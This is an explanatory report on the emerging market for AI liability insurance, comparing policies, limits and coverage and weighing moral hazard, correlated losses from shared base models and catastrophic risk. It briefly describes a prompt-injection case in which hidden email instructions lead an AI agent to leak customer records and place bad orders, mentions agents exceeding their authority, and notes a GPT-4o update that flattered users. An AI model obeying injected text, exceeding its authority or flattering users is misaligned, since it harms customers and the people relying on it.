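Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O policy pays first for losses from data breaches, ransomware, system outages and failures of technology services. Armilla's policy covers losses from a model's behaviour when no cyber event has occurred. If an incident involves both, the rules allocate the claim according to the type of harm. The policies have separate limits, $25 million or more for AI and $10 million for cyber, so an AI claim does not use up the money available for a cyber attack.

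An attacker might hide instructions in an email that a company's AI agent then obeys. Suppose the agent leaks customer records, which costs $2 million, and places bad orders for clients, which costs another $1 million. Allocation by harm suggests that the cyber policy would pay for the leak and the AI policy for the orders. But the attack itself might count as a cyber event, which would put the whole $3 million on the cyber policy. The outcome is uncertain because Chaucer has announced the principle but not the detailed rules.

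Having Chaucer on both policies should make a dispute less likely. The insurers still have some competing interests, because Axis and Convex share the AI risk and moving a claim from one policy to the other changes who pays.

Some AI losses may fit neither policy. AXA XL and S-RM describe four scenarios: a deepfake payment fraud, an AI-related data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. The breach and the defective output clearly fit within Vanguard AI. Its cyber policy covers system outages, though Chaucer does not say whether that includes an outage at an outside AI provider. The announcement does not mention payment fraud, which companies usually insure under a crime policy.

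### Competing products

Munich Re has insured model performance since 2018 through aiSure, and its payout trigger is the easiest to check. Like Armilla's CLIP, aiSure funds a vendor's guarantee of accuracy. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives the example of a fraud detector that promises to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. The payment follows from a contract, so nobody has to sue. Munich Re now offers this cover with the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic. Underwriters need historical data that compare the model's predictions with what actually happened. This requirement suits fraud detection or property valuation but would be hard to meet for a new chatbot.

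Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), based in San Francisco, ties its policy to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Its cover includes hallucinations, intellectual property infringement and data leakage. With a common standard, customers know in advance what they have to satisfy. Armilla reviews each system individually and does not publish its pass marks, but it can examine more closely how one model performs in one job.

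Testudo, another managing general agent, began underwriting in January 2026 for medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. Its cover has a "claims-made" litigation trigger, which means the policy that applies is the one in force when someone brings the claim. CSIS mentions no accuracy threshold for this cover.

Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026, and Cowbell, a cyber insurer, followed in November with a policy for small firms that use AI agents. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that Cowbell pays for both the customer's own losses and claims by others. The policy's triggers include an agent exceeding its authority or acting without a required approval, inaccurate outputs, model drift and manipulation by an attacker. A company could prove many of these events without measuring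 an error rate, which would have helped considerably in a case like Air Canada's.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, emerged in October 2026 with $10 million in seed funding. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), it inventories a company's agents, blocks decisions that break the company's rules and measures each agent again whenever its model, tools or data change. It then insures the remaining risk. The repeated measurement addresses a weakness of one-off assessments, which can go out of date with the next software update. Harbor also sells safeguards and insures the result, two businesses that Armilla's founders separated in 2024 because they saw a conflict of interest.

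| Product | What triggers payment | Highest limit | Checks required | Who carries the risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Third-party claim over an AI failure, with a performance threshold in at least some cases | US$25 million per insured, US$5 million per model | Technical review of each system | Chaucer, Axis Capital, Convex | Armilla AI |
| aiSure with Mosaic | Model misses its guaranteed accuracy | €15 million | Past predictions compared with outcomes | Munich Re and Mosaic | The Royal Gazette |
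| AIUC | Agent failures such as hallucination or data leakage | US$50 million per insured | Audit against AIUC-1 | Lloyd's-backed or other syndicates, not named | Leung and colleagues |
| Testudo | Lawsuit over generative AI | Not given | Not given | Lloyd's-backed, insurers not named | CSIS, Leung and colleagues |
| HSB | Not given | Not given | Draws on public catalogues of AI threats | HSB, part of Munich Re | Leung and colleagues |
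| Harbor | Agent fails or causes a loss | Not given | Inventory and repeated measurement of agents | Not given | Insurance Journal |

AIUC's maximum limit is twice Armilla's, but a typical customer may not be able to buy that much cover, and none of these sources gives a price. A buyer may also not need a separate policy, because some insurers are adding AI cover to their existing ones. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy is narrower. It covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

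### What the products claim to cover

Leung and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of the market. They checked 55 threats to AI systems, from hallucination to deepfake fraud, against 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gave 1,430 combinations. Three people independently coded each combination as covered, silent, excluded or not publicly addressed. They coded 44 threats as covered by AIUC, 30 by Armilla, 22 by Testudo and 12 by aiSure.

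These figures reflect insurers' public statements rather than what they would pay. The coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it or used a broad term, such as "AI Model Error", that could plausibly include it. Leung and colleagues call the results an upper bound and say that a count based on policy wording would be substantially lower.

The method can be generous, as it was in scoring Armilla. The coders counted intellectual property infringement as covered, although Armilla's own list includes only trade secrets and confidentiality. They also counted prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. Under Vanguard AI, that might be a cyber event and so be covered by Chaucer's policy instead.

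The gap between AIUC and Armilla is also less meaningful than it looks. Nine of the 14 extra threats come from a draft catalogue of flaws in the add-on "skills" that agents use, and several of those overlap with threats elsewhere in the list. aiSure scores low partly because it is designed to promise one measurable result and does not cover most kinds of lawsuit.

A high count need not match the losses that companies suffer. In a companion study, Leung and three colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, which accounted for none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Drift was central to Armilla's original policy, but the public record does not yet show how often it leads to a claim. It is probably undercounted, because a model that slowly gets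 worse seldom makes the news.

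## Whether insurance can reduce AI risk

Supporters of AI insurance expect it to prevent losses as well as pay for them. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Cristian Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, compares it with the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings and penalized dangerous ones. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, a competitor of Armilla, and Trout was consulting for the company.

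Insurance could reduce AI risk because insurers that pay for AI failures have a financial reason to prevent them. They can charge less for safer systems and refuse to cover dangerous ones. A vendor that is refused cover will lose sales if customers demand proof of it before they buy. Insurers can also learn from each claim what went wrong and share that with other policyholders.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent from medicine. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims records to find out which practices were dangerous, and doctors who adopted the safer practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the report calls the project a major cause of the decline.

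Armilla's main contribution to the argument is its claim that customers now demand proof of cover. Alongside that claim, it cites a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, in which 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers saw a need for dedicated generative AI cover. The survey shows that companies want cover for themselves, but doesn't show that they demand it from suppliers.

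Insurers have also been much less selective in refusing coverage than the argument requires. CSIS describes the industry as regulating AI "by withdrawal". A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, so it gives neither a reason to improve.

### Pricing without claims data

Insurers usually set premiums using years of past claims. Armilla had none for its liability policy, but its chief executive, Ramakrishnan, said it didn't need them. Thaler, in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, quotes him as saying that Armilla can "project out the probability of that model failing". Ramakrishnan added that data from testing hundreds of AI systems also indicate what losses a failure would cause.

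The second claim is harder to believe than the first. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a year and tests show that it gets 5% of them, or 50,000, wrong. If one error in 10,000 leads to an insurance claim and each claim costs $20,000, the insurer should expect to pay $100,000 a year. If one error in 1,000 leads to a claim, the expected cost is $1 million. The test result is the same in both cases, so only experience of real disputes can show which figure is right.

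Trout and colleagues suggest drawing some of that experience from older kinds of claims. A chatbot that gives bad financial advice creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does so. The comparison helps insurers estimate the cost of a claim, but it is less useful for estimating the number of claims, since a chatbot can give the same bad advice to thousands of people.

They also argue that even a long claims history would be a poor guide, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which means it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. This weakens established insurers' advantage, but Armilla's archive of past tests goes out of date just as fast. The test behind each policy does too, so the report recommends repeating technical tests as often as every quarter.

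Nuclear power provides some evidence that insurers can estimate risk with very little data. They estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. But reactors change slowly, and the insurers sent engineers to inspect them.

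Armilla has since been more cautious. *Ready or Not* (Lockton Re, 2026), which the broker Lockton's reinsurance arm published with Armilla in February 2026, recommends treating AI as its own category of risk, a change that would suit both companies commercially. Baiju Devani, Armilla's chief technology officer and a co-author, said at its release that the "underwriting toolkit needs to develop at pace" to model and price AI risks. That is hard to reconcile with a claim that Armilla could already price them accurately.

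### The assessor's conflict of interest

Armilla earns money from insuring the systems it assesses, which gives it a reason to pass weak ones. Trout and colleagues think involving an insurer solves this sort of problem because an insurer has to pay when it is wrong, but at Armilla the carriers pay the claims and the company keeps its share of the premiums.

If that share were 15%, Armilla would earn $15,000 on a $100,000 premium, even if the carriers later paid a $5 million claim, and nothing if it turned the customer away. A contract can reduce the temptation to accept risky customers by paying a larger commission when claims are low. Armilla has not published its commission terms.

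The carriers can also withdraw Armilla's authority to issue policies if its judgement proves poor. With few policies, they may take years to notice. If Armilla sells ten policies that each have a 2% yearly chance of a claim, there is an 82% chance of a year without claims. If lax testing doubles the risk to 4%, that chance is still 66%. With 200 policies, the carriers would expect four claims a year at 2% and eight at 4%, a difference that is much easier to spot. The carriers' exposure is therefore a weak check on a new business, but it improves as the number of separate risks grows.

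Competition also discourages strict testing. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that many cyber insurers still use questionnaires instead of more accurate methods because they fear upsetting clients. Armilla's technical reviews are more demanding than a questionnaire, so it could face the same pressure if rivals offer cover with less scrutiny.

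### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, since someone else bears the loss. Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers can do more than offset this moral hazard. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that private insurers are sometimes better than governments at collecting the information that safety rules depend on, and could create better incentives. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they point out that regulators are not paid for performance.

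Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that most of what insurers do about moral hazard just limits the damage it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the failures that such critics point to, including that insurers underprice risk to win customers and that some help policyholders hide information.

For example, a company might have a 2% yearly chance of causing $10 million of harm. A safeguard that costs $50,000 a year would halve that chance, saving $100,000 a year on average. If the company had enough money to pay for the harm, it would buy the safeguard. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it would have no financial reason to. If the insurer offered a $100,000 discount for having the safeguard, the company would again have reason to buy it, but Abraham and Schwarcz's point is that it would then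 be only as careful as it was without insurance.

A start-up with only $2 million, however, can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $20,000 a year on average and isn't worth buying. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. If the start-up has $10 million of cover at a premium that reflects its risk, the safeguard cuts the premium from $200,000 to $100,000 and becomes worth buying. Insurance then makes the company safer than it would be without it.

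The start-up would be unlikely to do this voluntarily, because it would pay $200,000 to avoid an average loss to itself of $40,000. A customer or the law has to require it. Proof of cover therefore matters more to the argument than Armilla's marketing suggests, and the amount of cover the customer asks for matters too.

Trout accepts that moral hazard often outweighs insurers' efforts to reduce risk, and looks for the conditions in which it doesn't. Trout thinks insurers can do much less to improve safety where the risks are small or a product harms its own buyers, because customers already punish bad products. Most of what Armilla insures is of this kind. Trout thinks insurers could do more to prevent rare catastrophes that harm third parties, because companies tend to be overconfident about these risks and could not pay for the damage.

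### The record of cyber insurance

Governments have tried relying on insurers to make computer systems safer. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would identify the best defences and give discounts to companies that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that the cyber insurance market grew but did little to strengthen security. Schwarcz also co-wrote the critique with Abraham, so the two are not fully independent.

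Cyber insurers couldn't measure risk well, because a questionnaire might record that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but miss the old accounts where it was switched off. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

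Insurers also learned less from claims than participants in the 2012 meeting had hoped. The lawyers they supplied to manage investigations sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because plaintiffs could use it in court. An AI company facing a lawsuit would have the same reason to avoid such a record.

Other researchers give cyber insurers more credit. Kenneally (2025) says in *Artificial Insurance* that companies adopted multi-factor authentication significantly faster once insurers required it. Trout and colleagues compare loss ratios, the share of premiums spent on claims, at the 20 largest cyber insurance groups. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They also cite a German survey in which losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses, but by 250% across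 the economy.

Neither comparison shows that insurance made anyone safer. The best insurers may have chosen more careful customers, and careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance. The stronger example, multi-factor authentication, suggests that insurers can spread a safeguard that is cheap, easy to check and already known to work. AI has few such safeguards. Kenneally notes that even in cyber security, the industry has tried for at least ten years to agree on which controls are effective and has not succeeded.

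Discounts may also be too small to matter. Cyber insurers take up to 25% off premiums for excellent security, according to Trout and colleagues. On a $40,000 premium, that saves at most $10,000 a year, far less than the salary of one safety engineer. The risk of losing a contract for lack of insurance would be a much stronger incentive.

Schwarcz and Wolff make exceptions to their criticism. They expect insurers to build reasonable models of self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. They also accept that narrow performance guarantees can work where companies have used an AI system for some time. Armilla's warranty resembles these guarantees, so the criticism applies more to its liability policy.

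### Correlated losses

Insurers depend on their customers' losses being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer sells 200 policies with limits of $5 million, and each has a 2% yearly chance of a full loss. It should expect four losses a year, or $20 million. If the losses are independent, the yearly total will exceed $50 million less than once in 300 years.

If all 200 customers use the same base model, and each year it has a 2% chance of failing and causing a full loss for all of them, the expected loss is still $20 million a year. But on average the insurer would pay nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $1 billion in the remaining year.

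Premiums are also higher when customers share a base model. The expected loss is $100,000 per policy in both cases, but the insurer must also hold enough money for a bad year. If it needs $50 million for the independent policies and investors want a 10% return, this adds $25,000 to each premium. If it needs $1 billion because all the customers share one base model, this adds $500,000. Splitting the customers equally among three base models would cut the loss from one failure to about $333 million, which is still far more than the insurer would face with independent losses.

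The insurer can't learn about a failure of the shared model from claims data until one happens. There is an 82% chance that none will happen in ten years, and in that case the insurer will look highly profitable the whole time.

The example is extreme, since a real failure would affect some customers much more than others. Trout and colleagues report that many developers also keep a second company's model ready as a backup. But they also report that three companies supply over 80% of the base models in use, and that one update can change many products at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after users complained that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. At the release of the Lockton Re report, Devani said that AI would eventually cause such systemic events.

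Insurers mainly protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding failures at the companies that supply base models. This keeps insurers solvent but leaves their customers with the loss. No public product that Leung and colleagues examined covers losses that hit many insured firms at once.

### Catastrophes beyond private insurance

Losses from an AI inventing a refund policy are frequent, limited in cost and easy to price after enough claims. An AI-assisted biological attack is a very different insurance risk. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide some cover for disasters costing up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. Armilla's highest limit is $25 million, or 0.05% of $50 billion.

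A company has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets once the damages exceed its insurance and its own assets. An essay in Noema describes an AI system that kills a million people. Any realistic award would bankrupt the developer, so liability for the last 900,000 deaths would add no deterrence. The essay proposes adding punitive damages, which are meant to punish, to the compensation a company owes. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested imposing them for smaller accidents that resemble an uninsurable one, while the company can still pay.

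In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that courts would struggle to judge which accidents are close enough to a catastrophe, and that companies might decide that paying for good lawyers is a safer investment than safety research.

### Compulsory and state-backed insurance

Requiring insurance would deal with start-ups that have too little to lose, but only if courts would hold them liable. Researchers responding to a California working group's draft report warned that insurance "likely will not work without liability" (Institute for Law & AI, 2025). If nobody can successfully sue an AI company, its insurer has nothing to pay for and no reason to demand precautions.

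California has so far chosen reporting over liability. In 2024, its governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some AI companies liable for harm. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. It caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Schwarcz and Wolff support the emphasis on reporting because it would produce the data insurers lack.

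Trout proposes a narrow insurance requirement for a few leading AI developers. The insurance would cover catastrophes, not everyday errors, and developers could not insure themselves through companies they own. Ideally, they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a reason to police the others, because all of them would share the cost of any one developer's accident.

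The model for using insurance to reduce AI risk is the American nuclear power industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer to cover them. Owners must belong to the institute to buy this insurance, and the inspections affect their premiums. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents have since declined sharply.

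The precedent is not entirely clear. The plant's operators already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer when the accident happened, and the government's power to withdraw licences helped the mutual system to work. Trout acknowledges both points. A mutual of AI developers would also be small. If it had five members, a $50 billion disaster would cost them $10 billion each.

Governments can cover losses too large for any private group to pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act, conventional insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a US nuclear accident and the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, with the government as a backstop. The United States also backs terrorism insurance, which insurers abruptly stopped offering after the attacks of September 2001. Trout and colleagues describe that programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders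 less careful.

Trout's 2024 proposal tries to avoid this by charging AI developers according to the estimated risk. They would pay the government a fee each time they trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. In return, the government would cover disasters that private insurers could not. Nuclear operators, by contrast, paid fees based on a plant's maximum power output, so they saved nothing by running it more safely.

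The government would get its estimates by surveying experts, including the developers, and paying more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as most other respondents answer honestly. Developers would want to understate the danger to reduce their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee and surveying far more independent experts than developers. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing, and even honest experts could still be wrong about a kind of disaster that none of them has seen.

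The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would contribute more to projects that several developers support. Trout (2024) says in a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. The state could not compensate anyone for human extinction, so for that risk the fee would be useful only if it led developers to take more care.
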